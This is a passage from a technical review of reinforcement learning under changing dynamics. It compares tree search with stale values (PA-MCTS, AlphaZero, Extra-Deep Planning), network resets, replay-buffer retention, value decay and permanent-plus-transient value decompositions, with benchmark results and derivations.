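| Cliff Walking, 30% chance of slipping | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Lunar Lander, wind power 20 | 113 | −119 | −253 | 113 |

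The clearest success is Cart Pole at a gravity of 50, about five times the original. An agent that acts on the stale values alone drops the pole after 22 steps, yet adding those values to the search raises the search's score from 779 to the maximum. The stale values may still rank the actions correctly in most states, and the search may correct them in the few states where a mistake is fatal. The bound on how far values can change doesn't predict this success. Cart Pole is deterministic, so any change in gravity changes the next states and makes η equal to 2. With γ = 0.99, the bound lets values change by up to 19,800, although no discounted return can exceed 100.

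The full results cover 17 changed settings, and PA-MCTS beats both of its components in seven of them. One of those seven results, for the 1.0 kg pole, is doubtful because the stale network scored exactly 500, Cart Pole's standard time limit, in every run. Those runs may have ended at 500 steps while the other methods could continue to 2,500.

In Cliff Walking and Lunar Lander, mixing never beat the better component alone. The shortest route in Cliff Walking runs along the edge, and in the changed version the agent sometimes slips towards the cliff, so the α selected in the trials was 0, which discards the stale values. In Lunar Lander, the selected α was high because a short search rarely finds a good landing. AlphaZero's Lunar Lander scores are uninformative because its network had not converged after 96 hours of training.

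AlphaZero did better than PA-MCTS with the 1.2 kg and 1.3 kg poles. With a 1.5 kg pole, every method scored 2. Pettet and colleagues suggest that the task is extremely difficult at that mass, but later results don't support this. Keplinger and colleagues, who also used a time limit of 2,500 steps, increased the pole's mass from 0.1 to 1.5 after the first step. With a current model, search alone scored 679 and AlphaZero scored 902.

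On Frozen Lake, search alone did better on slipperier ice, which seems odd. The map has only nine cells, with holes to the right of the start and in the bottom left corner. Every cell has an action that can't lead into a hole. At the start, for example, the agent can push left against the outer wall, and it will either stay put or slide down to the next safe cell. A policy that always takes these safe actions never falls in, and it needs about 40 steps on average to reach the goal when the agent moves in the intended direction 63% of the time. The best score in that setting was 0.59, so all four methods were far from the best policy unless the time limit was very short. On the most slippery ice, pushing against the wall moves the agent down as often as trying to move down does, which probably makes the safe action easier for a short search to find.

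### An inaccurate model and the cost of searching

In practice an agent estimates the new dynamics from sensors. To imitate this, Pettet and colleagues added random errors, with standard deviations of up to 10 m/s², to the gravity in the agent's simulator while the real gravity stayed fixed. At a gravity of 500, PA-MCTS still beat AlphaZero in most tests, and it beat search alone and the stale network by a large margin. But an error of 10 is only 2% of 500, and the simulator's other parameters were all correct. Errors in the mass of the pole produced a similar pattern, and PA-MCTS had its main advantage there when the agent could search only briefly.

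In these experiments, searching took less time than retraining. In Cart Pole, PA-MCTS took 49 seconds with 100 iterations and 249 seconds with 300. Updating the old Q-network took 430 seconds, and updating AlphaZero's network took almost nine hours. However, the agent retrains once but searches every time it acts. If the search times are for one episode, as their size suggests, then two episodes at 300 iterations already take longer than updating the Q-network. The gap is much larger on Frozen Lake, where 3,000 iterations took less than a second and updating the Q-network took 31 minutes. For an emergency service, it also matters when the computation happens, because the service can retrain in the background but has to search while a caller waits.

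### A stale network inside the search

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind developed for Go, chess and shogi, uses its network at two points in the search. The network gives each state a value v and each action a probability π, its estimate of how likely the action is to be a good one. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, give the usual rule for moving down the tree, which picks the action with the highest

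Q̄ + C π √N / (1 + n)

Here Q̄ is the action's average value so far, N and n count visits as before, and C sets the amount of exploration. When the search reaches a new state, it uses v instead of playing on at random. After the environment changes, stale values influence both which futures the agent examines and how it scores them. In PA-MCTS, stale values have no effect until the search ends.

This can make the search almost useless. On the most slippery version of Frozen Lake, AlphaZero reached the goal in 11% of runs, about as often as the stale Q-network without any search, while ordinary MCTS reached it in 87%. Pettet and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's poor result to its use of a trained network instead of real rollouts. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) shows the same weakness in a board game where a brick blocks one square. AlphaZero trained with the brick in a single position beat a perfect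 opponent 100–0 on the familiar layout and lost 0–100 on a changed one. When the brick's position varied between two squares during training, AlphaZero won 100–0 on both. Varied training is a good remedy if the designer can foresee the kind of change.

A stale network can also be better than random rollouts. Keplinger and colleagues tested a version of Cliff Walking in which each fall subtracts 100 points and returns the agent to the start. The agent had a current model and moved as intended 80% of the time. AlphaZero scored 63, the best of three fixed mixtures −43, and search alone −847. A random rollout in this version can fall again and again, so its return depends very little on the first move. AlphaZero avoids this problem because it doesn't use rollouts. In Pettet and colleagues' version, the episode ends at the first fall, and AlphaZero did much worse than search alone. The ranking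 of these methods therefore depends heavily on details of the environment.

### Searching past a blocked opening

Tamassia and Böhmer examine how AlphaZero fails when a familiar route closes. Their 8 × 8 mazes have the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, separated by two horizontal walls. Each wall has one opening, at its left or right end. The agent trained on a maze with the two openings at opposite ends, then had to solve mazes in which one or both openings had moved. It had a correct model of the new maze. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal within 100 steps, and the discount factor was 0.95.

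At a newly blocked opening, the network's value is still high because the goal used to be close. If the agent tries to go through, it bumps into the wall and stays where it is, without penalty. Each bump in the search therefore lowers the value only by the 5% discount. If the detour has half the value of the blocked route, a simulated path needs 14 bumps in a row before the blocked route looks worse. This is the closed-door problem from H-step lookahead, but here the search also divides its simulations among many branches. AlphaZero then averages over all the simulations, so the early high estimates continue to raise the result.

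One might expect more exploration to help. But the stale action probabilities direct AlphaZero's exploration, and exploring evenly instead produces a wide, shallow tree that doesn't reach past the obstacle. Tamassia and Böhmer propose the opposite in an algorithm called Extra-Deep Planning (EDP), which makes three changes:

- **Greedy search.** It sets C to 0, so each simulation follows the action with the highest average value. This gives a narrow, deep tree.
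- **Tree reuse.** After a real move, it keeps the part of the tree that begins at the agent's new state. If several parts do, it keeps the deepest. Standard AlphaZero usually starts a new tree after every move.
- **Loop blocking.** If a state appears twice on the same simulated path, it removes the action that led back there. Since a bump leaves the agent in the same cell, a path can't include one, and the search has to continue to a cell that isn't yet on the path.

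EDP still uses the stale values to decide which of the remaining cells looks best. It doesn't retrain the network. As in standard AlphaZero, the agent makes the move the search tried most often.

They trained ten networks from different random seeds and evaluated each with ten more seeds, for 100 runs per maze and search budget. Using several networks matters because a network's stale values in rarely visited cells depend partly on chance during training. For a fair comparison, they also tuned C for two versions of AlphaZero, one with the network's action probabilities and one with even exploration. The best settings were 0 and 0.1, so greedy search suited standard AlphaZero too.

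EDP did better than both versions of AlphaZero in every changed maze. The difference was largest when both openings had moved, which reverses the whole route. AlphaZero's return stayed low in these mazes even with a relatively large budget, while EDP solved them with a small one. Removing the network's action probabilities helped AlphaZero in some of the mazes where only one opening had moved, but it still did much worse than EDP.

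Tamassia and Böhmer then removed EDP's features one at a time in the two reversed mazes:

| Change to EDP | Effect on return |
| --- | --- |
| More exploration (C = 1) | Clearly lower with small budgets, less so with large ones |
| No tree reuse | A larger drop, which also shrinks as the budget grows |
| No loop blocking | Close to zero at every budget |

Without loop blocking, an agent placed near a blocked opening built a search tree of 512 nodes, eight times as many as the maze has cells, but the search stayed in the corner by the old opening and never got past the wall. With loop blocking, the search spread through the maze and reached the goal several times. Loop blocking isn't sufficient by itself, however, and the paper reports that each feature on its own brings only a modest benefit.

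In a deterministic maze, loop blocking can't remove the shortest route, because that route never visits a cell twice. Where moves are unreliable, loop blocking may remove the best action. The cautious policy on Frozen Lake, for example, depends on pushing against a wall and often staying in place. Tamassia and Böhmer restrict their method to deterministic, fully observable environments. For continuous states, where exact repeats are rare, they suggest treating two states as the same if the distance between them is below a well-chosen threshold.

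The comparison shows that EDP handles stale values better than AlphaZero does, but not how much those values contribute, because it doesn't include the same search without a trained network. Loop blocking alone forces the search to keep moving into new cells, which might be enough to solve a small maze.

The thesis behind this work, *Change of Plans!* (Tamassia, 2025), also tries to detect the change directly, using criteria for finding where the learned values no longer fit the model. One of its algorithms lowers the value estimates along the affected paths. The closed door in the corridor causes such a mismatch because no action there matches the old value any more. The thesis extends the tests to 16 × 16 grids and to a driving task with parked cars as obstacles.

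### Large problems, unknown dynamics and drift

In several of these environments the agent doesn't need old values. Frozen Lake has 9 cells, Cliff Walking 48 and the mazes 64, so value iteration with a correct model can solve any of them exactly in well under a second. Cart Pole and Lunar Lander have continuous states, which makes their values harder to recompute, but they are still far smaller than the ambulance problem that motivates PA-MCTS. None of the experiments tests a problem of that size, where exact recomputation is impossible and a search can examine only a tiny share of the options.

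The agents in these studies also received the new dynamics, exactly or with small errors. *Act as You Learn* (2024) presents a tree search, ADA-MCTS, for agents that have to learn them. It reuses a model rather than a table of values, starting its new model from the old one's weights. It acts cautiously while it collects experience and updates the model at regular intervals. Keplinger and colleagues compared it with methods that kept planning with an outdated model. On Frozen Lake, an outdated model and stale values were good enough after a small improvement in the dynamics, but not after a large deterioration. When the chance of moving as intended rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the best of three fixed mixtures of the two reached the goal in 74% of runs and ADA-MCTS in 49%. When the chance fell to 0.4 instead, the best mixture reached the goal in 16% of runs and ADA-MCTS in 67%.

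Pettet and colleagues and Tamassia and Böhmer tested only a single change. Keplinger and colleagues also tested drift in Cart Pole by making the pole heavier after every step. When the agent received the current mass at each step, but no forecast of later masses, a mixture at α = 0.25 lasted 1,392 steps on average, compared with 703 for search alone and 204 for AlphaZero. At α = 0.5, however, the mixture lasted only 96 steps. Without updates to the model, the mixture at α = 0.25 lasted 109 steps, fewer than search alone (149) or AlphaZero (251).

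When the dynamics drift, a search tree kept from the previous step contains simulations of the old dynamics, so an agent that reuses it relies on stale search results as well as stale values. Tamassia and Böhmer expect reuse to become less effective or even harmful in this setting unless the agent corrects the tree for each new change.

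## Experiments that decay or reset old values

An agent without an up-to-date model of its environment must correct its value table from experience, so it corrects only the values of states it visits. States it has stopped visiting keep the values they had on its last visit, however much the environment has changed since.

Neural networks add two more problems. Many agents train on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, so they keep learning from the old dynamics after the environment changes. A network that has trained for a long time on one task may learn the next one worse than a new network would. All three problems are reasons to forget on purpose, by resetting the network, dropping old data or letting old values fade.

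### Resetting the network

The early evidence for resets comes from tasks that never changed. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic (SAC), which has a policy network and separate critics that estimate Q-values. In one version, they collected 100 transitions, updated the networks 100,000 times on those alone, and then continued training as usual. The agent had still not recovered almost a million transitions later.

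A second test showed that the problem was in the network, not its data. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly, but a new agent that started with the failed agent's replay buffer learned quickly.

"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes reinitialising the last layers of the network, or all of it, at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. With a full reset every 200,000 steps, SAC's typical score on a set of control tasks rose from 501 to 656. Performance collapses after each reset, but the agent usually recovers within a few thousand steps because it can relearn from the buffer. Emptying the buffer as well greatly reduced performance. Scheduled restarts with regret guarantees, by contrast, discard everything. If the dynamics change, a preserved buffer still describes the old environment, and a new network can learn the same stale values from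 it.

Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn *loss of plasticity*. In *AltNet*, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025) say a network has lost plasticity if training improves it less effectively than it would a freshly initialised network. They note that the cause is unknown. Inactive neurons, growing weights and a shrinking variety of internal features often accompany the loss, but there are counterexamples for each. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theoretical account in which the gradients driving learning shrink as training goes on.

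AltNet avoids the collapse after a reset by using two networks. One acts while the other learns from the shared buffer. At fixed intervals they swap roles, and AltNet resets the network that has just stopped acting, so an untrained network never controls the agent. Averaged over the learning curve, AltNet scored about 38% higher than plain SAC and 12% higher than ordinary resets, again on tasks that stayed the same.

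A gain from resetting doesn't show what was wrong with the old network, because a reset removes both bad values and any loss of plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three control tasks with added noise. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew as observations became noisier. But in the most difficult settings, the main failure was diverging Q-values rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

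### When one task spoils the next

*Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the task does change. In the study's first version, *Reset & Distill* (2024), a simulated robot arm had to learn three tasks in a row: sweeping an object into place, pushing one past a wall, and closing a window. A new network learned the wall task within 3 million steps, but a network that had first learned to sweep failed at it completely in the same number of steps. This happened with both SAC and PPO, an algorithm that trains only on fresh data.

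This is a more persistent form of the negative transfer in the corridor example, where copied values kept a Q-learning agent walking to the wrong branch. General loss of plasticity doesn't explain it well, because the same network then did much better on the window task. Four published remedies for plasticity loss also failed to restore the normal success rate on the wall task.

Ahn and colleagues therefore reset both the policy network and the critic before every task. To keep old skills, they train a second policy network to imitate each finished policy. They measured transfer as the success rate on a task learned in sequence minus the rate when learned from scratch:

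| Task sequence | SAC, same network throughout | SAC, reset for each task | PPO, same network throughout | PPO, reset for each task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little negative transfer expected | −0.10 | −0.00 | −0.38 | +0.03 |
| Severe negative transfer expected | −0.50 | −0.04 | −0.62 | +0.03 |

PPO has no replay buffer, so its losses can't come from old data and must come from the networks.

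These results are weaker evidence about stale values than they may seem. A new task brings new objects and rewards, a more drastic change than a decayed bridge. The reset also replaces the old policy network along with the critic, so the experiments don't show how much harm the old values do by themselves. Resetting every time also wastes knowledge when the next task is similar. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection and uses a statistical test to choose how to start each new task.

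### Old transitions in the replay buffer

Old data is misleading after a change, but there is usually a lot of it. Suppose an agent estimates one number about the present dynamics by averaging N measurements. A share ρ of them come from the old dynamics and are off by M, and each measurement has random noise of standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average is then ρ²M² + σ²/N. If the agent uses only the newest w measurements, and all of these are fresh, the error is σ²/w. Dropping the old data is therefore better when

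M > (σ/ρ) √(1/w − 1/N)

If the newest 25 of 100 measurements are fresh, the old data still helps as long as the dynamics have changed by less than 0.23σ. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) derive a general version of this threshold in which some of the newest data is stale too.

The experiment tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker controlled by DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment from replayed experience. One version trained on its whole replay buffer and another on only the newest 10,000 transitions. The table gives average returns after the environment changed.

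| Change | Whole buffer | Newest 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 |
| Half and full strength in alternation | 481 | 290 |
| None | 936 | 735 |

So forgetting works better than remembering when a loss of motor strength is permanent, but worse when the same loss comes and goes. The effect of forgetting also depends on the size of the loss. In a separate set of runs, forgetting lowered the score by 154 points when the motors kept 60% of their strength and raised it by 68 when they kept 50%.

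The benefit came from using recent data, not less data, since a random sample of 10,000 transitions from the whole history did worse than the full buffer. Clearing the buffer once, when the change occurred, worked better still. It scored 425 after the permanent loss of strength, compared with 288 for keeping the newest 10,000 transitions and 220 for keeping the whole buffer in the same set of runs. But an agent has to know when to clear the buffer, and under alternating dynamics even a single clearing lowered the score by 175 points. With a different learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, forgetting old data had no clear benefit after motor damage and still hurt performance under alternating dynamics.

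Yang and colleagues also tried to make the choice automatically, using only the motors' measured response. Their detector found the permanent change one episode after it happened in all five runs, but the rule they then used to decide whether to drop old data gave the right answer in only three.

*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) uses a criterion other than age to prioritize stored transitions, namely how much a change in dynamics alters action values. It reports an 11.54% improvement over the best earlier replay methods on four simulated control tasks. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) regularly clears the buffer and partially resets the networks by perturbing their weights instead of replacing them. Moderate perturbations worked best, and strongly perturbing the policy was especially harmful.

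### Pulling values towards a baseline

Clearing the buffer leaves the network's values for unvisited states as they were. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, address these directly. Besides its ordinary updates, their agent draws states at random from the whole state space, whether or not it has been there lately, and moves their values slightly towards a fixed baseline b. In a table, the update for a sampled state s is

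Q(s, a) ← (1−f) Q(s, a) + f b   for every action a

where f is the decay rate, between 0 and 1. In states the agent visits often, ordinary learning counteracts the decay. In the others, the values gradually approach b. The idea comes from models of animal behaviour in which the values of actions not taken fade.

The method, SsVD for short, treats all actions in a state alike. With a tabular value function, it therefore narrows the gaps between the action values of a state the agent no longer visits without changing their order. The greedy action stays the same, but the agent needs less new evidence to change it.

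With a neural network there are no separate entries to change, so Störck and colleagues add a term to the training loss. For DQN, the standard deep Q-network, it is

(1/n) Σ ‖ Q(s, ·) − [ (1−f) Q⁻(s, ·) + f b ] ‖²

The sum runs over n sampled states, and Q(s, ·) is the list of values for all actions in s. Q⁻ is a frozen copy of the network, which DQN already keeps for computing its learning targets. The term trains the network to give values slightly closer to b than the copy does, and it needs only states, not rewards or transitions. In SAC, which handles continuous actions, the agent samples an action along with each state and adds the term for each critic. In the experiments on changing environments, n was 5% or 25% of the ordinary training batch.

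### Why the bound favours all or nothing

Suppose the agent last learned about an action τ steps ago, and the decay has applied at every step since. Let k = (1−f)^τ be the share of the old value that remains. The present estimate is then

Q_now = k Q_old + (1−k) b

The correct present value Q* can be split in the same way, as k Q* + (1−k) Q*. Subtracting gives the error:

Q_now − Q* = k (Q_old − Q*) + (1−k) (b − Q*)

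Let e₀ be the size of the error at the last ordinary update, and let u be the most that the correct value can change in one step. After τ steps, the old value is wrong by at most e₀ + uτ, so

|Q_now − Q*| ≤ k (e₀ + uτ) + (1−k) |b − Q*|

The right side is a weighted average of the largest possible stale error and the baseline's error, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the smaller of the two. The best decay rate is therefore 0 if the stale error is smaller and 1 if the baseline's error is smaller.

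For example, let the correct present value be 8, the baseline 0, the initial error 1 and the drift 0.05 per step. The baseline is wrong by 8, while the old value may be wrong by up to 1 + 0.05τ after τ steps, which reaches 8 at τ = 140. By this bound, it is better to keep the old value before that point and to replace it with zero afterwards.

This result minimises the bound, not the error itself. Suppose the stored value is 12, which is wrong by 4, and the baseline is wrong by 8. Minimising the bound then means keeping the stored value, but a mixture with k = 2/3 gives exactly 8, the true value. Partial decay can do better than either extreme whenever the old value and the baseline are wrong in opposite directions. The loss bound for PA-MCTS has the same limitation. In practice the agent doesn't know Q* or u, and Störck and colleagues chose small decay rates of 0.0015 or 0.015 after trying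 a few values.

### What the baseline does to exploration

The choice of b also affects where the agent goes. In the repaired bridge example, the agent still values Bridge at 7.63 and Road at 8.1. With b = 0, the value of Bridge falls, so a greedy agent has even less reason to try it. If b = 10 and learning keeps Road at 8.1, the value of Bridge rises above Road's after 15 decay updates at f = 0.015, and the agent tries the bridge and discovers the repair. A high baseline works like the exploration bonus in Dyna-Q+ and has the same drawback.

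Störck and colleagues tested high baselines on stationary problems that are hard to explore. One was DeepSea, an N × N grid in which only one of 2ᴺ action sequences reaches the treasure. Their agent reliably solved grids up to N = 50.

### Six changing environments

The main experiments used three environments with changing dynamics and three in which only the rewards changed. In CartPole, the force that pushes the cart fell in small random steps from 10 to 1 or less. In MountainCar, where a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill, the engine lost up to a quarter of its power. In InvertedPendulum, the cart became lighter. Two versions of a lunar lander task switched the target between two pads about eight times per run on average, and ChooseBox switched the reward between two boxes.

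The agent was not told of any change and had only one copy of the environment. The comparisons included periodic resets in the style of Nikishin and colleagues, a penalty that pulls the network weights towards their initial values, and PPO. The table shows average returns over all of training, from ten runs each. The base agent is SAC for InvertedPendulum and the continuous lander, and DQN for the other environments.

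| Environment | Base agent | With decay | With resets | With weight penalty | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Changed dynamics* | | | | | |
| CartPole | 98.9 | 394.3 | 213.8 | 108.3 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar | −187.3 | −177.3 | −187.3 | −171.9 | −147.8 |
| InvertedPendulum | 945.0 | 984.1 | 911.0 | 901.1 | 860.1 |
| *Changed rewards* | | | | | |
| Lander, continuous actions | −25.7 | −0.3 | −4.1 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
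| Lander, discrete actions | −280.6 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 24.1 |
| ChooseBox | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Decay beat its base agent and periodic resets in all six environments, and it beat the weight penalty in four. PPO had the highest return in three environments, two of which had changed dynamics. Decay had the best average rank, 2.0 against PPO's 2.3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several margins were small, and among the environments with changed dynamics, decay's clearest gain was in CartPole.

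PPO discards its data after each round of training, so its strong results suggest that old transitions cause part of the trouble. SsVD doesn't change the replay buffer, which in the continuous lander task was large enough to hold every transition of the run, including those that pointed to the wrong pad. But using only fresh data isn't a complete solution either, since PPO failed to learn ChooseBox and its return in InvertedPendulum fell sharply late in training.

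It is less clear how much of decay's benefit comes from forgetting outdated values. When Störck and colleagues repeated the comparison in environments that did not change, decay still improved on the base agent in all of them except ChooseBox, where the two were equal, so some of the benefit must come from something else.

Every step in MountainCar has a reward of −1, so no correct value can be positive, but DQN gave very large positive values to states near the goal. Double DQN, a variant designed to reduce overestimation, still reached values of several thousand, whereas with decay they stayed at a few tens. Replacing the network's unbounded activation function with a bounded one also prevented the divergence. So decay partly addresses diverging Q-values, the same problem that Bordne and Biedenkapp found in noisy tasks, which can occur without any change in the environment.

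Decay also helped the MountainCar agent respond to the weakening engine. A baseline of 0 is optimistic when every step gives a reward of -1, so the states just outside the agent's usual path had high estimated values. Once the familiar swing no longer got the car up the hill, the agent tried those states and found longer swings that did.

### The cost of forgetting

SsVD needs a way to sample states. For a robot arm, the designer may know the permitted range of every joint. For the small ChooseBox world, Störck and colleagues could generate all 2,016 possible states with the simulator. Camera images are much harder to sample, because random pixels almost never form an image the agent could see. With many variables, most random combinations may be physically impossible, and the agent would then mostly update values for states that can't occur.

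The other drawback is that decay erases values whether or not they will be needed again. At f = 0.015, 140 decay updates reduce a stored value of 8 to 0.96. If the old conditions then return, the agent has to learn the value almost from scratch. The bound doesn't account for such a return, because its stale error e₀ + uτ grows with every step.

The experiments with changed dynamics don't test a return to earlier dynamics, because force, engine power and cart mass only ever fell. The landing pads and boxes did switch back, and decay still beat the base agents, but those switches changed the reward rather than the dynamics. The closest evidence on recurring dynamics is the walker with alternating motor strength, where dropping old data lowered the return by about 40%. Gradual drift can also revisit old conditions, and *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*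 found that, under gradual drift, methods that protect what the agent has learned did better than resets.

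## Experiments that keep old values and learn a correction

An agent that may need its old values again can keep them unchanged and learn a separate correction, which is the difference between the present values and the old ones. It acts on the sum of the old values and the correction. If the old conditions return, it only has to drop the correction.

### A permanent part and a transient part

Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, split each action value into a permanent part and a transient part:

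Q(s, a) = Q_P(s, a) + Q_T(s, a)

The transient part learns after every step. Its update is ordinary Q-learning, except that the whole correction goes into Q_T:

Q_T(s, a) ← Q_T(s, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The permanent part stays fixed in the meantime. When the task changes, the agent goes back over the states and actions it has visited and moves Q_P a small way towards the sum:

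Q_P(s, a) ← Q_P(s, a) + β_P [ Q(s, a) − Q_P(s, a) ]

It then resets Q_T to zero. An agent that doesn't know when the task changes does this every k steps, but multiplies Q_T by a decay factor λ between 0 and 1 instead of resetting it.

For example, suppose the bridge alternates between good repair (p = 1) and decay (p = 0.2), and the agent explores enough in each phase to learn the correct values of Bridge, 9 and 7.63. After many phases, the permanent value of Bridge is close to their average, 8.32. Road is worth 8.1 throughout. With both step sizes at 0.1, one cycle changes the value of Bridge as follows:

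| Moment | Permanent | Transient | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge has just decayed | 8.32 | 0 | 8.32 |
| After one failed crossing | 8.32 | −0.08 | 8.24 |
| The agent has learned the new value | 8.32 | −0.69 | 7.63 |
| After the permanent update and the reset | 8.25 | 0 | 8.25 |
| Engineers repair the bridge and the agent learns this | 8.25 | 0.75 | 9.00 |
| After the permanent update and the reset | 8.33 | 0 | 8.33 |

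A Q-learning agent coming out of a good phase needs eleven failed crossings in a row before it switches to the road. This agent needs three, because it starts from 8.32 instead of 9. Because the reset puts Bridge back above Road, it also discovers the repair, which a greedy Q-learning agent would miss. But if the bridge is in good repair in fewer than about a third of the phases, the average falls below 8.1 and the agent starts every phase on the road.

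Anand and Precup's theorems cover a simpler case, in which the agent stores its values in a table and evaluates one fixed policy. The theorems show that an ordinary learner makes exactly the same estimates at every step as an agent that splits its values, provided it starts from the permanent values and has the same data and step sizes. In this case, the split therefore doesn't change how the agent learns within a task, and its only advantage is a better starting point.

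If the tasks come independently from a fixed set, the permanent values converge to the average of the tasks' correct values, weighted by how often each task occurs. This average has the lowest possible expected squared error at the start of a new task. In the bridge example, that expected squared error is 0.47. Keeping the last phase's values would give 0.94, because the next phase has an even chance of being the other kind, in which case the error before squaring is 1.37. In general, keeping the last task's values doubles the expected squared error, averaged over the tasks the agent may be coming from.

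The result depends on the phases being independent. If each phase resembles the one before, the latest values may well be closer to the next phase's values than the long-run average is. The method does even worse with a one-way change, because every reset brings back part of the stale value. With β_P = 0.1, the permanent part needs 22 updates to lose 90% of its error. Anand and Precup leave continuous change, such as wear in a robot's parts, to future work.

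### Mostly changes in reward

Most of the 2023 experiments changed only the rewards. In one, a Q-learning agent crossed a 6 × 6 grid with two goals, whose rewards of +1 and −1 swapped every 50 episodes. The agent with two parts found a good policy soon after each swap. Ordinary Q-learning took longer to reverse its old values, and an agent that reset its table had to learn the grid again. Anand and Precup attribute the advantage to averaging. When two tasks have opposite rewards, both goals have the same average value, so the agent needs only a small correction to choose the right one. The same should be true of the corridor with swapped buttons. In cell 4, the average is about 8.15 for both buttons, whereas the old Q-value is 1.71 higher for the wrong button.

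In the experiments so far, the agent was told when the task changed. When it isn't told, the results depend on k and λ, but for every k tested on the grid, at least one λ beat Q-learning. Anand and Precup then tested a neural network version on two larger problems. JellyBeanWorld is an endless grid of coloured items whose rewards changed every 150,000 steps, and the mix of items varied from place to place. The other problem switched at random among three miniature Atari games every 500,000 steps. The two-part agent did better than an ordinary DQN on both, by a large margin in JellyBeanWorld and a smaller one on the games. It also beat a DQN that was told which game it was playing and had separate outputs for each. A DQN with a large replay buffer did badly because its stored samples went out of date.

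Among these tests, the transition function changed only in the games, where the rewards and observations changed too. But the games are a poor test of stale values. A Breakout screen looks different from a Space Invaders screen, so a large enough table could have separate entries for each game, and none would go out of date. The agent has to overcome interference inside a network that stores all the games' values in the same parameters.

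### Separate features for each part

If the permanent and transient parts share features, the permanent part can pick up details of the latest task that won't last. Anand and Precup (2026) therefore give each part its own features in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. In a city, the permanent features might encode the map, and the transient ones might encode a road that is closed today.

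The permanent and transient values provably converge when both are linear in their features. The permanent value of a state is then θ·φ(s) and the transient value is w·z(s), where φ and z are lists of features and θ and w are the weights the agent learns. The main conditions are that the tasks are drawn independently from a fixed set, the agent follows one fixed policy, and the permanent step size shrinks faster than the transient one. Because of this difference in step sizes, θ is practically constant while w converges. θ then changes as if w had always converged already, and it converges too. It stops changing when the transient corrections, averaged over tasks, contain nothing that the permanent features could represent.

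The theorem allows the dynamics to differ between tasks, so it applies when the environment changes. But it doesn't cover an agent that changes its policy as it learns, and it doesn't establish how fast an agent adapts. Its main use is to rule out divergence, which is a risk when two learners correct each other.

The small experiments again changed only the rewards. In a chain of 20 states, the correct values were the sum of one fixed pattern and another whose weight changed with every task. The permanent part was correct after one task when it had features for only the fixed pattern, but it kept oscillating when it had features for both. In a seven-state chain where a large and a small reward swapped ends every 50 episodes, the agent readjusted within five episodes. Its transient part had a single feature, chosen to match the location of the reward. The results are clear, but the designers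 had supplied the right division of features in both experiments.

For larger problems, the permanent part is a neural network and the transient part is a table of individual observations. The agent turns each observation into a set of tokens, such as "tree in row 2, column 3", and assigns it to a bin with a hashing method called MinHash. The probability that two sets get the same hash is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two. For example, two 63-cell views that differ in three cells share 60 of 66 distinct tokens, so any one hash matches with probability 0.91. Similar observations therefore tend to share a bin, but each has its own slot there. A parameter ρ sets how much of an observation's value comes from its own slot and how much from its neighbours.

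The image task has five states, and the agent sees each one as photographs from particular categories. One of five actions earns 1 and moves the agent on with probability 0.8. The others carry a small penalty and leave it in place with the same probability. The correct action changes every 100,000 steps, without warning. This seems to change the dynamics as well as the rewards, because the action that used to move the agent on now usually leaves it in place. As with the swapped buttons, the optimal state values stay the same and only the actions' roles change.

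The new method recovered quickly after each change in 30 runs. PQN, a deep Q-learning method designed for many parallel copies of the environment, recovered slowly. Neither the table without a permanent network nor the 2023 design with a neural network for each part learned a useful policy. So splitting the values isn't enough by itself, and the results also depend heavily on how quickly and precisely the transient part can learn.

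Another test comes closest to comparing correcting old values with discarding them. Agents trained for 250,000 steps, then had 50,000 more to adapt after the correct action changed. Agents using the new method adapted faster than agents that were told when the change happened and reset their last layer or their entire network. This is direct evidence for keeping old values, but the problem is tiny and the old state values are still correct after the change.

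The largest test was Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements such as collecting coal and making an iron pickaxe. The rules don't change, but the agent meets new situations as it progresses. With 1,024 games in parallel, the new method reached a return of 10 in under 50 million steps, half as many as PQN. It reached 15 within 150 million steps, while PQN needed over 200 million. But it took about twice as long per step, so it needed about as much time as PQN to reach 10 and probably more to reach 15. With two games in parallel, the running times were much closer, at 16–18 hours for the new method and 14–15 for PQN.

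### Adding a network after each change

Gradient-boosted DQN (GB-DQN) leaves the old values in place permanently. Lee and Lee (2025), in *GB-DQN*, borrow the idea from gradient boosting, which builds a predictor by repeatedly fitting a new model to the errors of the models so far. After a change, the agent freezes its existing networks, whose sum is Q_old, and trains a new network h to predict the remaining Bellman error:

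δ = r + γ max Q_old(s′, a′) − Q_old(s, a)

The new values are Q_old + αh, where α = Σδh / Σh² is the multiple of h that fits the sampled errors best.

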